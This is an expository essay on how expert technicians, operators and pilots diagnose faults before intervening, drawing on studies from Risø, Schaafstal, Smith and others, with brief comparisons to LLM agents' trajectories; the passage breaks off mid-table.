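# Diagnosing before acting: how expert technicians troubleshoot, and whether AI agents do the same

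## What troubleshooting is and how it has been studied

Troubleshooting is finding out why a system has stopped working as it should and then fixing it. Mechanics, electronics technicians, plant operators, doctors and programmers all do it. Psychologists and engineers have studied it since the 1950s, often in military or industrial laboratories that had technicians to train. Much of their debate is about how much a troubleshooter should find out before changing anything.

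Suppose a conveyor belt in a packing plant stops in the middle of a shift. Joel, the technician on duty, has seen motors burn out on this line, so he fits a new one and resets a tripped switch in the control cabinet. The belt runs for forty minutes, then stops again. Marta takes over. Before changing anything, she measures the supply voltage, which is normal, and sees that the same switch has tripped. It is an overload relay, which cuts the power when a motor draws too much current for too long. With the power off, she turns the rollers under the belt by hand, and one of them hardly moves. Its worn bearing has been making it drag on the belt, so the motor has been drawing more and more current, and the relay has been cutting the power as it should.

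The worn bearing is the fault, the underlying defect. The stopped belt and the tripped relay are symptoms, observable signs that something is wrong. Symptoms can appear some distance from the fault, as the tripped relay in its cabinet did. Marta's voltage reading was a check, an action that gives the troubleshooter information without changing the system. Replacing the motor, as Joel did, was an intervention, an action that changes the system. His hypothesis, a candidate explanation that a check could count against, was that the motor had burnt out. It was reasonable, and he could have tested it in a minute or two by measuring the resistance across the windings. Marta ended with a diagnosis, the explanation a troubleshooter commits to. Hers included both the fault and how it produced the symptoms, from bearing to motor to relay.

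Resetting the relay was a mitigation, meaning that it restored service without removing the fault. Joel achieved this by accident, but with a lorry waiting at the loading dock, Marta might sensibly have done the same on purpose. Replacing the motor was not a complete waste, since the second stop is good evidence that the old motor was not the cause. But the replacement used up a motor and forty minutes, and it left Marta with a machine that differed from the one that had failed.

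### Four subtasks and the loop between them

One of the most widely cited accounts of how this work divides up comes from Schaafstal, Schraagen and van Berlo (2000), in *Cognitive task analysis and innovation of training*. A cognitive task analysis works out what reasoning and knowledge a job calls for, where an older kind of task analysis would list only the visible actions. Schaafstal and her co-authors based theirs on two observational studies of troubleshooting in natural settings, which they read against the existing literature. It has four subtasks, and Dounas-Frazer, Van De Bogart and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the role of model-based reasoning while troubleshooting an electric circuit*, spell them out:

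1. Describe the problem. The troubleshooter establishes what the system is doing wrong and also what it is still doing right, using first measurements, inspection and drawings.
2. Generate causes. Experienced people often recognise the pattern of symptoms. Someone who meets the problem for the first time has to reason from how the system works, or go to the manual.
3. Test. This means choosing a test, setting up the instrument, reading it correctly, and comparing the reading with what a healthy system would give. If the two agree, the suspected cause is out.
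4. Repair and evaluate. The troubleshooter makes the repair and then measures again to see whether the system now behaves normally.

People repeat these subtasks. When a test rules out a suspected cause, the troubleshooter goes back to generating possible causes. They do the same when the symptoms persist after a repair, because either the repair missed the fault or the system has more than one. Joel was at this point after his second stoppage.

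Order still matters when troubleshooting loops. *A method for cognitive task analysis* (Schaafstal and Schraagen, 1992) gives an earlier and more detailed list of eight steps, which Schaafstal had drawn from comparing expert and novice operators in process industry: identify the symptoms, judge how serious the problem is, determine possible faults, order them by likelihood, test, determine repairs, determine the consequences of those repairs, and evaluate the result. Expert operators followed that order closely. Novices did not judge the seriousness of the problem, work out the consequences of a repair or evaluate their reasoning afterwards. They also jumped to repairs much sooner, without testing whether the repair suited the situation. The four-part list does not include judging seriousness or foreseeing consequences as separate steps, although both bear directly on when to intervene.

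*Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator* (Rasmussen, 1976) describes operators rather differently. Rasmussen, an engineer at the Danish Atomic Energy Commission's Risø laboratory, laid out the full sequence from noticing a signal to acting on it, and found that skilled operators seldom went through all of it. They started partway through, changed the order, or went straight from an observation to a task. This probably conflicts with Schaafstal's finding less than it seems to. Schaafstal's operators were diagnosing, whereas Rasmussen's recordings from power stations covered start-ups, which are largely familiar work. He saw operators reason step by step only when they noticed something uncertain or ambiguous. The fixed order seems to matter most when the troubleshooter does not already know the answer, though I would not call this a law.

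### Asking people to think aloud

Nobody can see a hypothesis, so researchers ask people to talk while they work. They transcribe the recording, cut it into segments at the pauses, and assign each segment to a category such as "testing" or "evaluation". Schaafstal and Schraagen are fussy about the wording of the request. "Please think aloud while you are carrying out your task" is right. Asking people to tell the researcher what they think is wrong, because it invites them to theorise about themselves. At least two coders who do not know the hypotheses under study should then sort the segments and agree on more than 80% of them, or reach a value above 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts lucky agreement:

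κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two coders who agree on 84% of segments, where guessing alone would give 50%, have a kappa of (0.84 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.68. Their raw agreement is high enough to pass, but their kappa is not. Both figures measure only how consistently the coders sorted the speaker's words, not whether those words were true.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is a famous statement of that larger doubt. In one experiment it reviews, people took painful electric shocks during a learning task and then agreed to repeat it. Those given only a flimsy reason for repeating it learned better and showed weaker skin responses than those given a good reason, as if the shocks now hurt less, but they did not report significantly less pain. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining their own behaviour often rely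 on a general theory of what would plausibly cause it, rather than on memory of the actual process.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, accept many of those results but dispute how widely they apply. They argue that people can report whatever they are attending to at that moment, and that inaccurate reports arise when a researcher asks about something the person never attended to and so has to infer. By this reasoning, researchers can rely on a technician saying "I'm measuring the supply now, I expect 24 volts" during the work, but not on the technician's answer an hour later to "Why did you suspect the supply first?"

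Another worry is that thinking aloud changes the work itself. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested 24 students on four kinds of task. Thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the students chose between gambles, lowered it by 14 points when they added three-digit numbers in their heads, and made no reliable difference to anagrams or visual patterns. These large effects look like exceptions in the wider literature. *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (2011), a meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants, found that plain thinking aloud had an average effect on performance of r = −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Asking people to describe or explain their thoughts, however, made them perform better than people who worked in silence. Every form of reporting tended to slow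 people down.

The most direct evidence comes from *Verbal protocol accuracy in fault diagnosis* (Brinkman, 1993), in which people diagnosed faults while talking, in silence, and with a report afterwards. Talking made them considerably slower but did not change their accuracy or strategy, and what they said about strategy during the task was more valid than what they recalled later. So a think-aloud recording is decent evidence of which steps a troubleshooter took and in what order, but poor evidence of their normal speed. It also captures little of what the speaker does by habit. Rasmussen's power-station operators mentioned few instrument readings and hardly any planning, and he inferred that long practice had given them routines they could not put into words.

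### Field studies, planted faults and expert–novice comparisons

Rasmussen studied operators in real workplaces because he did not believe that a model of them could be built by adding up isolated laboratory experiments. The main drawback of fieldwork is that researchers cannot control when malfunctions happen. Too few occurred in the power stations, so he turned to technicians who repaired electronic equipment and, with a colleague, analysed 40 of their think-aloud recordings. In normal conditions, the technicians made a rapid stream of measurements and judged each one separately. Where measuring was risky or unpleasant, they slowed down and reasoned carefully from the information they already had. A laboratory study in which everyone worked at the same safe bench would have missed this difference. But faults vary from job to job in a field study, so a short search may reflect either a skilled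 technician or an easy fault.

Planting the fault removes that ambiguity, since everyone faces the same problem and the researcher knows the answer. Dounas-Frazer and his co-authors gave eight pairs of physics students a malfunctioning circuit to repair. *A Procedural Guide to Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hall, Gott and Pokorny, 1995) describes a United States Air Force interview method that uses no hardware and is based on studies of over 200 aircraft maintenance technicians. One expert invents a fault, a colleague who does not know it says what to do next, and the first expert supplies the result of each step. For each step, the interviewer records the action, the reason for it, its result, and what the colleague takes the result to mean.

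Hall and colleagues require that the solver not know the source of the problem, because experts who don't know it consider a much wider range of hypotheses than those who do. An account reconstructed after the repair will therefore probably make the search look more direct than it was. However, their method asks technicians for reasons at every step, and this sort of request improved performance in the meta-analysis. The technicians may therefore have been more careful in the interview than they were when working on the aircraft.

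Planted faults also tend to be small, safe and electrical. *Troubleshooting in Engineering Education* (Romeo and Olewnik, 2025) reviewed 52 papers from 1980 to 2024 and found that half concerned electrical engineering and related fields. It suggests this is probably because hiding a bad component in a circuit is cheap and simple. Only 13% of the papers involved practising engineers, and 21% asked participants to think aloud. Many of the rest measured the number of faults repaired or the time taken, which cannot distinguish a sound diagnosis from a lucky part swap. A student at a bench also knows from the start that there is a fault to find, and loses little if finding it takes all afternoon, whereas Marta was working with the line stopped.

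Finally, researchers compare more and less skilled people. In *Uncovering Expertise-Related Differences in Troubleshooting Performance*, Van Gog, Paas and van Merrienboer (2005) tracked students' eye movements as they thought aloud while troubleshooting simulated circuits. Each circuit had several faults, such as a 3-volt battery that was far too weak for its three lamps. The better students spent relatively more time both on studying the circuit before they acted and on evaluating what their first action had done. This is consistent with Schaafstal's finding that novices rushed to repairs. The support is weak, however, because the study compared only the top five and bottom five of 26 participants, none of whom was an expert. Four of the bottom five were also still at school, while all of the top five were in higher education.

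Even a large comparison of this kind would not show why experts do better. Experts look longer before acting, but they also know more, and looking longer may do little for someone who does not know what to look for. Separating these two explanations requires a training experiment. In one reported by Schaafstal and colleagues, technicians who learned a structured method solved twice as many malfunctions as those with traditional training.

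### When the troubleshooter is a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM agent is such a model working in a loop. The model receives a task and a list of tools, such as a command that prints a log file or one that restarts a service. It writes a request to use a tool, and ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from there until it stops or reaches a set limit. The recorded sequence of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results is called the trajectory. An agent with read-only tools can only check. An agent with write access, meaning permission to change files, settings or running programs, faces Joel's choice between checking and intervening at every turn. Restarting a frozen program may well get it working again, but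 may also erase the contents of memory that would have explained why it froze. An action can be an intervention even when its purpose is to learn something, as when an agent restarts a service to switch on more detailed logging.

An agent's trajectory is like a think-aloud recording with a much better record of actions. The tool calls and results show what the agent looked at and changed, in order, including routine steps that a human expert would not mention. The caution that Nisbett and Wilson urged about people's explanations of their own behavior also applies to the agent's written reasoning, because a plausible reason for restarting a service may not be what led the agent to restart it. Researchers can also restore the system to its broken state and run the same agent again with no memory of the first attempt, whereas a person like Marta would remember it.

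## Describing the fault before explaining it

Expert troubleshooters usually start by describing the fault. They confirm that the symptom is real, find out what still works, ask what has changed recently, and look up what has gone wrong with the system before. They can do this without a hypothesis, though one often occurs to them along the way.

When a malfunction could hurt people or wreck equipment, the description also has to cover the danger. *The Operator's Diagnosis Task under Abnormal Operating Conditions in Industrial Process Plant* (Goodstein, Pedersen and colleagues, 1974) divides a control-room operator's work into six phases. In the second, right after noticing a change, the operator asks "what can go wrong and when?" A rough answer is enough, and the operator can often judge how far the trouble could spread and how much time is left by seeing which part of the plant the alarms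 come from. The operator finds the primary cause in the fifth phase, once the plant is in a safe condition.

### Confirming the symptom and finding what still works

Gauges fail too, so a surprising reading is worth checking, ideally with a different instrument. It is also a mistake to dismiss a true reading because it is surprising. Rasmussen (1969), in *Man-machine communication in the light of accident record*, found signs in accident reports that operators distrust instruments when these indicate an unlikely but dangerous condition. He compares them with the French astronomer Lalande, who was mapping the sky in 1795 and observing each area twice. In one area, a star had moved relative to its neighbours by the second observation. Lalande knew stars do not move like that, so he crossed out the first observation, put a question mark beside the second, and carried on. The apparent star was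 Neptune, which was not discovered until half a century later. Lalande's doubt was reasonable, but he could have resolved it by observing the area again.

Finding out what still works mostly narrows the problem. Marta measured normal voltage at the conveyor, so she could stop thinking about the power supply, though she had learned nothing about the bearings. Goodstein and colleagues point out that identifying which sections of a plant are behaving abnormally is much simpler than establishing the primary cause, because so many failures and combinations of failures are possible. A machine with 20 parts has 20 possible single faults but 190 possible pairs. If the 20 parts belong to four sections, the troubleshooter can start with four easy questions, asking whether each section is working normally.

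A description made too early can mislead. Goodstein (1986), in *Training Diagnostic Skills for Nuclear Power Plants*, the report of a Nordic research project, warns that a disturbance that has just begun will not yet have affected every reading it eventually will, so its early symptoms may look like a different fault. Operators whose instructions cover the symptoms only in part may also be tempted to pick out the readings that complete a familiar pattern. For both reasons, Goodstein recommends a fixed routine for collecting data, which also gives control room operators a place to return to after an interruption. These arguments come from experience with operators rather than measured effects, but they fit what psychologists have found about people's attachment to a first idea, which the next section discusses.

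### Asking what changed and what has failed before

Accident records give one reason to ask what changed. Rasmussen reviewed 29 serious accidents from 1959 to 1965 at nuclear reactors, chemical plants that treated radioactive material, and "hot cells", the shielded rooms in which people handle such material by remote control. Most began during unusual work, such as a first start-up, an experiment or maintenance, and only about five began during routine operation. At the reactors, a typical accident started when somebody left the plant in an abnormal state after a repair, a test or a calibration. Later, the operator at the console either had too little data to notice or misread the data. In such a plant, asking who worked on it last and what they did takes little time and has a good chance of producing a useful answer.

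Asking what changed recently will be less useful for ordinary breakdowns than the accident files suggest. Human mistakes set off roughly three quarters of the 29 accidents, whereas a British reporting system that also collected minor faults put the human share at 10%. Rasmussen took this to mean that designers foresee technical failures better than human ones, so the human ones more often get past the safeguards and become accidents. Ordinary faults can develop without any recent change, as when a bearing wears out over six years. The value of the question also depends on the trade. When Rasmussen looked at about a hundred air accidents, he found very few aircraft that maintenance crews had left unsafe, presumably because work on grounded aircraft had long been routine.

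The system's history gives the troubleshooter something to compare the present symptoms with. Goodstein and colleagues suggested that control-room computers should let operators "freeze" a set of abnormal readings and, after a successful diagnosis, label it with the cause. The next operator to suspect that cause could then compare the stored readings with the current ones. They also wanted to store readings because the abnormal values disappear once a plant shuts down, and realistic tests of how it functions become difficult.

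Researchers studying computer-controlled manufacturing interviewed expert troubleshooters, observed them on the plant floor, and ran a computer-based experiment on how the layout of control displays affects troubleshooting. Even the experts had difficulty collecting background information, testing hypotheses, attempting repairs and forming beliefs about causes. Many of the remedies the researchers proposed were for managers and engineers to carry out. They wanted plant managers to change their policies, and engineers to modify existing control hardware and software and design the next generation better. A technician who skips the history may do so because nobody at the plant fills in the repair log, or because the controller displays only an error code.

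### Symptomatic and topographic search

Once troubleshooters have a description, they can look for the fault in two ways. In symptomatic search, they compare the present symptoms with known symptom patterns until one matches. In topographic search, they work through the system to find where it departs from normal operation. Both terms come from the Risø laboratory. Venkatasubramanian and Rengaswamy (2003), reviewing the kinds of knowledge used in fault diagnosis, still treat the two methods as the fundamental approaches.

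Suppose that Marta's next job is a cooling pump. It draws water from a tank through a strainer, a metal mesh that catches debris, and pushes it through a valve and a cooler and back to the tank. The flow has dropped from 40 litres a minute to 15. A symptomatic search might go like this:

1. She notes the pattern. The flow is low, the needle on the pump's outlet gauge is flickering, and the pump is rattling as if it had gravel in it.
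2. She compares this with earlier cases. Last spring, the same rattle and flicker came from a clogged strainer, which was starving the pump of water.
3. The match gives her a candidate, a clogged strainer.
4. She checks it before opening anything, because a low tank or air leaking into the inlet pipe can sound much the same.

A topographic search of the same pump needs no memory of last spring:

1. She takes a diagram of the system and traces the path of the water, noting the normal pressure at each gauge.
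2. Starting at the tank, she judges each reading simply as good or bad. The water level is good. The pressure just before the strainer is 0.2 bar above atmospheric, which is also good.
3. The pressure just after the strainer is 0.5 bar below atmospheric, when it should be slightly above. That is bad.
4. The trouble lies between the last good reading and the first bad one, and the only thing there is the strainer.

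Both searches end at the strainer, but they use the readings differently. The first relies on the content of each observation, the particular rattle and flicker, while the second uses only where each gauge sits and whether its reading is good or bad. For the second search, Marta also has to measure the right quantity. The same 15 litres a minute passes every point in the loop, so a flow meter would give a bad reading wherever she put it. Goodstein and colleagues say that in process plants generally, the variables that help with a topographic search reflect how each component is working rather than the balance of the whole flow. Often no gauge measures these variables directly, so the operator has to derive them from other readings.

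Goodstein describes a further kind of symptomatic search for cases where memory offers no match. The troubleshooter supposes a particular fault, works out from knowledge of the system what symptoms it would produce, and compares those with the real ones. If the valve after the pump were half shut, for example, the pressure between the pump and the valve would be higher than normal. Marta could reject that idea with one look at a gauge even if she had never seen a valve fail in this way. Goodstein calls this "hypothesis and test", and rates it against the other strategies by what each demands of the person using it:

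| Demand | Topographic search | Recognising a known pattern | Hypothesis and test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of observations | High | Low | Low |
| Load on short-term memory | Low | Low | High |
| Complexity of the reasoning | Low | Low | High |
| Need to have met the fault before | Low | High | Low |

On these ratings, recognition seems the most efficient strategy because it needs few observations and little thought, but it works only when the right pattern is already known. Two simultaneous faults can produce a combination of symptoms that matches neither fault alone, and a new fault has no known pattern. Topographic search works better in both cases because it requires only knowledge of how the healthy system behaves, which engineers can record in advance. However, it wastes information because it uses only whether each reading is normal and doesn't consider which parts have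 failed before.

In practice, people mix the strategies. During a topographic search, they often use a half-recognised pattern, such as a familiar kind of noise or instability, to decide where to look next. They tend to form hypotheses when a topographic search has narrowed the possibilities without identifying the fault, or when they vaguely remember seeing something similar.

### How the Risø technicians searched

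The best evidence on how skilled people combine these strategies comes from Rasmussen's 40 recordings of electronics technicians, which he analysed with Aage Jensen, the head of the laboratory's electronic maintenance group. Rasmussen recruited technicians known for finding faults efficiently. They were qualified users of the instruments but had not specialised in repairing them. The instruments were oscilloscopes, television receivers and multichannel analysers, which sort and count electrical pulses by size. He chose these instruments because, like a small industrial plant, they have several subsystems working together and a display that shows a good deal about what is going wrong.

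The technicians treated an instrument as units within units and worked inwards. Drawing on the first thirty cases, Rasmussen describes how they first used the display to choose a subsystem. Sometimes the display showed a feature that, with some reasoning, would have led almost directly to the fault. Technicians sometimes even remarked on such a feature aloud, but they would probably still use it only to choose a subsystem. They then set the display aside and began a routine inside the subsystem, starting with whatever general experience suggested, such as replacing the vacuum tubes, the glass components that did the work of transistors in older electronics. Next they measured voltages and waveforms and compared each with a diagram or a remembered normal value. They seldom reasoned from the physics of the circuit.

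These experts sometimes replaced a vacuum tube without checking first. Tubes wore out often, and because they plugged into sockets, swapping one was quick and easy to undo. If the instrument then worked again, the technician had located the fault.

The recordings showed that the technicians were following a plan even when their measurements would have looked erratic to someone only watching them work. Risø's *Electronics Department. Semi-annual report* (1971) criticises earlier studies and textbooks for judging troubleshooters against an ideal "rational man" who takes few measurements and deduces the rest. By that standard, the technicians wasted information, because they took readings that they could have worked out from earlier ones. But nobody had asked them to limit their readings. They wanted to finish quickly, and several easy measurements can be faster than one hard deduction.

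While searching for a fault, technicians also had to plan a route through the circuit diagram, find the same points in the real instrument, handle the probes, work out what each reading should be, and remember their place in the plan. Risø found that difficulty with one of these side tasks noticeably affected the main search. A good/bad judgement is quick, and the technician has to remember only the size of the area left to search, whereas a chain of deduction takes up short-term memory needed for the other tasks. Laboratory experiments that remove the side tasks therefore make careful reasoning look less demanding than it is at a real bench, and Risø advised great caution in generalising from them.

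A purely topographic search can locate a faulty component without revealing why it failed. Risø noted that technicians sometimes saw their task more as finding the faulty component than as explaining why the instrument behaved as it did. Finding the component is usually enough if the instrument worked until that component failed, but not if something else destroyed the component. For example, a technician who replaces a blown fuse has found a real defect, but if a short circuit blew the fuse, the new one will blow too. If a diagnosis must include how the fault produces the symptoms, the technician stopped searching too soon.

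### Why some experts make many checks and others few

The technicians in the Risø recordings were skilled and took measurements freely, which seems to contradict the common view that experts gather less information than novices because they know what to look for. *Analysis of expert reasoning in hardware diagnosis* (Reed and Johnson, 1993) provides evidence that looks more favourable to that view. It used interviews, observation and analysis of verbal records to study experts diagnosing complex computer hardware. The initial symptoms were usually not enough to determine the cause. The experts could have sought many thousands of further pieces of data but had time for only a few, and they had strategies for obtaining the most relevant. These strategies were specialised, yet general enough to work on most problems, including faults new to the experts.

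Reed and Johnson then built their account into a prototype expert system, a program that applies knowledge taken from specialists, to test whether that knowledge was adequate for diagnosis. Such a program can show that a set of strategies is sufficient to find faults, but not that the experts found them the same way. The central finding is also about what experts choose to look at, not whether they look at less than novices do. A novice who jumps straight to a repair, as Schaafstal's did, may make fewer checks than any expert, while one who measures at random may make far more.

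That leaves two groups of experts, one selective and the other apparently not. The likeliest explanation is that their checks had different prices. Suppose that a technician can find a certain fault either with ten readings and almost no thought, or with four readings and five minutes of reasoning. If each reading takes 20 seconds, the ten readings take 3 minutes 20 seconds, while the more thoughtful route takes 6 minutes 20 seconds. If each reading takes ten minutes, perhaps because the technician has to isolate the machine and remove a cover first, the totals are 100 minutes and 45 minutes. The two routes take equally long when a reading costs 50 seconds. An expert who wants to save time should measure freely below that price and stop to think above it. (How to choose among checks that differ in what they reveal is a further calculation, and belongs with the choice of the next check.)

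The Risø study comes close to testing this idea. Its technicians reasoned more carefully where measuring was unpleasant or risky, as the explanation predicts. The computer experts also fit, since they had far more possible data than they had time to check. Neither case is a controlled comparison. A dangerous job may make people more careful for reasons unrelated to how difficult it is to take a reading, and computers differ from oscilloscopes in many ways.

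The speed of taking readings does not explain everything the technicians did. Rasmussen included some cases designed to have an obvious short cut, and the technicians still used their standard methods to find the fault. He later put this down to habit, with familiar routines following one another along the path of least resistance. The technicians may also have been saving the mental effort of noticing a short cut and trusting it, but unless someone measures that effort separately, the same explanation could fit any routine, however slow. A researcher could test whether speed or habit governs the search by giving the same technicians similar faults and changing only how long each reading takes. If speed governs it, the technicians should take fewer readings as each one becomes slower, but if habit does, the number should hardly change.

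## Forming hypotheses and dropping them

Troubleshooters usually think of an explanation before they finish describing a fault. That first explanation influences which checks they make, which readings they notice and when they stop looking.

### The first hypothesis

Smith, Giffin and colleagues (1986), in *Modeling Fault Diagnosis as the Activation and Use of a Frame System*, asked pilots qualified to fly on instruments to diagnose a fault in an imaginary flight. In the scenario, a small plane is cruising in cloud at 6,000 feet. After fifteen uneventful minutes, the airspeed rises and the altitude falls, but the artificial horizon, which shows whether the nose is up or down and whether the wings are level, indicates that the nose is level. The pilots thought aloud, and an experimenter gave them any other readings they asked for.

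The fault was a failed vacuum pump. The pump drives the artificial horizon, which had started to sag to the right. The imaginary pilot had unknowingly turned left to level the display, putting the plane into a descending left bank. Smith and colleagues tested 26 pilots but analysed only 20, leaving out four who lacked knowledge the problem required and two who had misunderstood the scenario or the instructions. So when one of the remaining pilots failed, it was probably not for lack of knowledge.

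The pilots already had an idea in mind when they asked their first question, and they had formed ten different ideas from the same three readings, including ice, a loss of engine power and a mistake in their own memory. Eight suspected the pitot-static system, the tubes and ports that supply air pressure to the airspeed indicator and altimeter. Only two pilots used all three readings properly, and both started with the vacuum system. Some of the evidence for these early ideas comes from pilots' answers when the experimenter asked "Why?" just after their first question, so a few may have thought of the reason only after asking the question.

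Experiments on memory help to explain why so few clues are enough. Gettys, Manning and colleagues (1980) proposed in *Hypothesis Generation*, the final report of a project for the US Office of Naval Research, that each clue starts a search of memory and tags the hypotheses that fit it. A hypothesis comes to mind once it has collected enough tags. If one tag were enough, people would have to sort through hypotheses that fit one clue and contradict the others, and if every clue had to leave a tag, they would think of hardly any. From the hypotheses that people offered when they had one, three or six clues, Gettys and colleagues estimated the threshold at between two and three tags. A new hypothesis therefore often fits only part of the evidence, and the person who thought of it still has to check it against the rest.

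People also seem to hold very few hypotheses at once. The pilots concentrated on one and replaced it when it failed, rather than comparing several. Thinking aloud may exaggerate this, because nobody can describe two ideas at the same moment. But people do badly even when their only task is to list possibilities. For each problem, Gettys and colleagues chose the three most plausible hypotheses as the minimum a list should include. Only 19.9% of people thought of all three, while 50% thought of at least two and 92% at least one. People also greatly overestimated how complete their lists were. In *Hypothesis generation in an automobile malfunction inference task*, Mehle found that experts and novices both had these weaknesses when explaining car faults. A mechanic whose list omits the real cause is unlikely to choose a check that would reveal it, and has no reason to add to the list if it seems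 complete.

### What makes people give one up

A hypothesis is easiest to drop when it predicts a definite reading. Smith and colleagues describe a pilot's knowledge as a set of "frames", or stereotyped situations, such as a plane descending with its nose down. Each frame lists what the pilot should observe if the situation is real and what might have caused it.

Pilots who used the first list were testing their hypothesis. Those who suspected icing asked for the outside temperature, learned it was too warm for ice, and dropped the idea at once. One pilot began with the pitot-static system and asked whether the vertical speed indicator agreed with the altimeter. It did, and the airspeed was consistent too, so he moved on to the engine. After two normal readings there, he considered ice, and then the controls. He said he was becoming stumped, went back over the readings he had started with,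 and suddenly thought of the vacuum gauge.

Psychologists had earlier found it very hard to get people to look for evidence against their own ideas. The pilots often looked for it, probably because they knew which gauge would contradict which idea. They may not have been more open-minded than anyone else.

Using the second list means assuming that the hypothesis is true. Three pilots assumed that the plane was descending straight ahead and worked through the possible causes of a straight descent. When none fitted, they concluded that they did not have enough information for a diagnosis. They had seen no reading that showed the plane was flying straight. Nobody had mentioned the turn-and-bank indicator, but one pilot remembered picturing it at straight and level. None of the three could later recall the zero pitch reading, which was the clue that something was wrong with the horizon.

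A hypothesis can also change what people remember of the evidence. Another pilot correctly repeated the rising airspeed back to the experimenter. Less than 30 seconds later, when he suspected a loss of power, he said the airspeed was constant. He was checking whether the symptoms fitted his idea, but the idea had already altered his memory of them, and he would have avoided this mistake with written notes.

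### Do better troubleshooters make fewer checks?

Troubleshooters can also make checks without a hypothesis, hoping that an odd reading will suggest one. Recker, Govindaraj and Vasandani (1994), in *Troubleshooting Strategies in a Complex, Dynamical Domain*, call people who work this way "experimenters" and those who start from a hypothesis "theorists". The researchers looked for both types among naval cadets at Georgia Tech who used Turbinia, a computer simulation of an oil-fired marine power plant with about 100 components.

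In their first study, 30 cadets practised on 28 faults and then diagnosed ten more in a test, five of which they had not met before. Recker and colleagues analysed the new faults. They divided the cadets at the median number of mouse actions into a quick group and a slow group, with these averages per fault:

| Action | Quick group | Slow group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Viewing a gauge | 16.76 | 33.42 |
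| Viewing a component | 12.24 | 24.28 |
| Opening a diagram | 4.78 | 6.77 |
| Viewing the initial symptoms | 1.57 | 1.68 |
| Proposing a diagnosis | 3.57 | 4.42 |

The differences in the first three rows were statistically significant, and the gap in gauge viewing grew as the faults became harder. Recker and colleagues concluded that the less efficient cadets were experimenters, who ran more tests in search of an abnormal gauge, while the efficient ones searched the possible hypotheses better.

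The data don't fully support that conclusion. "Less efficient" meant making more mouse actions, and viewing gauges was the most common action, so the slow group was almost certain to view more of them. The mix of actions is more informative, and it hardly differed between the groups. Gauges accounted for 43% of the quick group's actions in these five categories and 47% of the slow group's. The slow cadets took about twice as many actions, in similar proportions. They may have had a worse strategy, or they may just have known less about steam engines, a possibility that Recker and colleagues also raise.

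A click on a gauge also looks the same whether the cadet is testing a hypothesis or browsing, and Recker and colleagues suggest both explanations. Elsewhere in the paper, they take the large number of tests as a sign that cadets were trying to confirm a hypothesis, and defend this as sensible. Most gauges in Turbinia read normal, so finding an abnormal reading where a hypothesis predicted one was real evidence for it.

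The second study had 24 cadets, but the researchers discarded one cadet's data after an experimenter's error. Each cadet practised on eight faults and then tried to diagnose eight in each of two test sessions. Some had a time limit for each fault, some a limit on gauge views, some both and some neither. Recker and colleagues set each limit at the average from the first study, rounded up. Cadets without a limit had ten minutes and 100 gauge views, which was plenty.

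Cadets with neither a time limit nor a gauge limit diagnosed the most faults (90%) and viewed the most gauges (17.85 per fault). Those with both limits viewed 9.95 gauges per fault and diagnosed 68%, while those with only a time limit viewed 14.56 and diagnosed 56%. Cadets with only a gauge limit viewed 14.00 and diagnosed significantly fewer faults than those with both limits, which is odd because they had the same gauge limit and more time.

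Recker and colleagues suggest that limiting both time and gauges made cadets behave more like theorists. They also say that time limits did not appear to harm performance, but this is true only on average. When gauges were unlimited, the success rate was 34 percentage points lower with a time limit than without one. None of these comparisons is very reliable, because each group had only about six cadets. But the group that made the most checks also solved the most problems, so the two studies together give little support to telling technicians to make fewer checks. Checking a gauge in Turbinia took one click, and the cadets, like Rasmussen and Jensen's technicians, measured freely when measuring was easy.

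### When experience suggests the wrong fault

Experience usually improves the first hypothesis. *Problem Solving in a Natural Task as a Function of Experience*, a study of car mechanics, reports that novices are worse than experts at diagnosing problems that aren't obvious.

In *Expert error in trouble-shooting*, Besnard and Bastien-Toniazzo (1999) looked for conditions that would reverse experts' advantage over novices. They suspected that novices might sometimes find a fault with fewer tests and avoid fixation (sticking to a hypothesis despite evidence against it). They gave both groups a faulty electronic circuit, and the novices did better. The study was exploratory, but later experiments point to a similar weakness. In *Expert error. The case of trouble-shooting in electronics*, Besnard (2000) found that experts took irrelevant actions when symptoms appeared in an unusual combination.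 He attributed this to rules, learned through long practice, about which symptom usually goes with which fault.

In *Troubleshooting in Mechanics*, Besnard and Cacitti (2001) found the same kind of error among expert mechanics. They describe experts as automatically matching symptoms to procedures based on surface cues. This usually works well, but it is rigid, and the expert may never find an atypical fault. Marta would have worked this way if she had heard the pump rattle and cleaned the strainer without checking it first.

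Experiments that use atypical faults show that experts can fail in this way, but they don't measure how often this happens at work. A habit that sometimes misleads can still save a lot of time. Suppose an expert can recognise and confirm a common fault in 5 minutes, while a systematic search takes 25. If the expert tries recognition first and drops a wrong guess after 5 minutes, an atypical fault takes 30 minutes. If one fault in ten is atypical, the average is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 7.5 minutes. An expert who clings to a wrong guess for an hour before starting the search needs 85 minutes for an atypical fault, but still averages only 13 minutes per fault, compared with 25 for always searching systematically.

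Willingness to drop a guess matters more as atypical faults become more common. An expert who clings to a wrong guess is slower than a systematic searcher once more than 25% of faults are atypical, while one who drops it promptly stays faster until 80% are. These calculations count only time, so they overstate the advantage of recognition wherever a wrong diagnosis can ruin a part or injure someone.

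### Premature closure in a record of actions

Premature closure means settling on a diagnosis before the evidence distinguishes it from the alternatives. Four of Smith's pilots did this. They asked for readings until they found that the artificial horizon was faulty, gave that as their diagnosis, and never asked for the suction gauge, which would have shown that the vacuum pump had failed. All four showed in a later test that they knew the pump drove the horizon. One explanation for stopping was "I just narrowed my vision down to one area". Smith and colleagues suggest that asking what could have caused a suspected problem, before accepting it as the final answer, would have prevented the mistake. LLM agents can make a similar mistake when they blame the first anomaly they find in a log.

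These pilots were right that the horizon was not working. What they lacked was a second hypothesis, and having one would have changed which check was worth making. Suppose a pilot suspects the horizon and looks at the turn-and-bank indicator. This is a good check, because if it showed level wings, the horizon might be correct after all. It shows a left bank, so the horizon is wrong. With only one hypothesis in mind, the pilot has finished. Now suppose it occurs to the pilot that the pump driving the horizon may have failed:

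| Check | If only the horizon has failed | If the vacuum pump has failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
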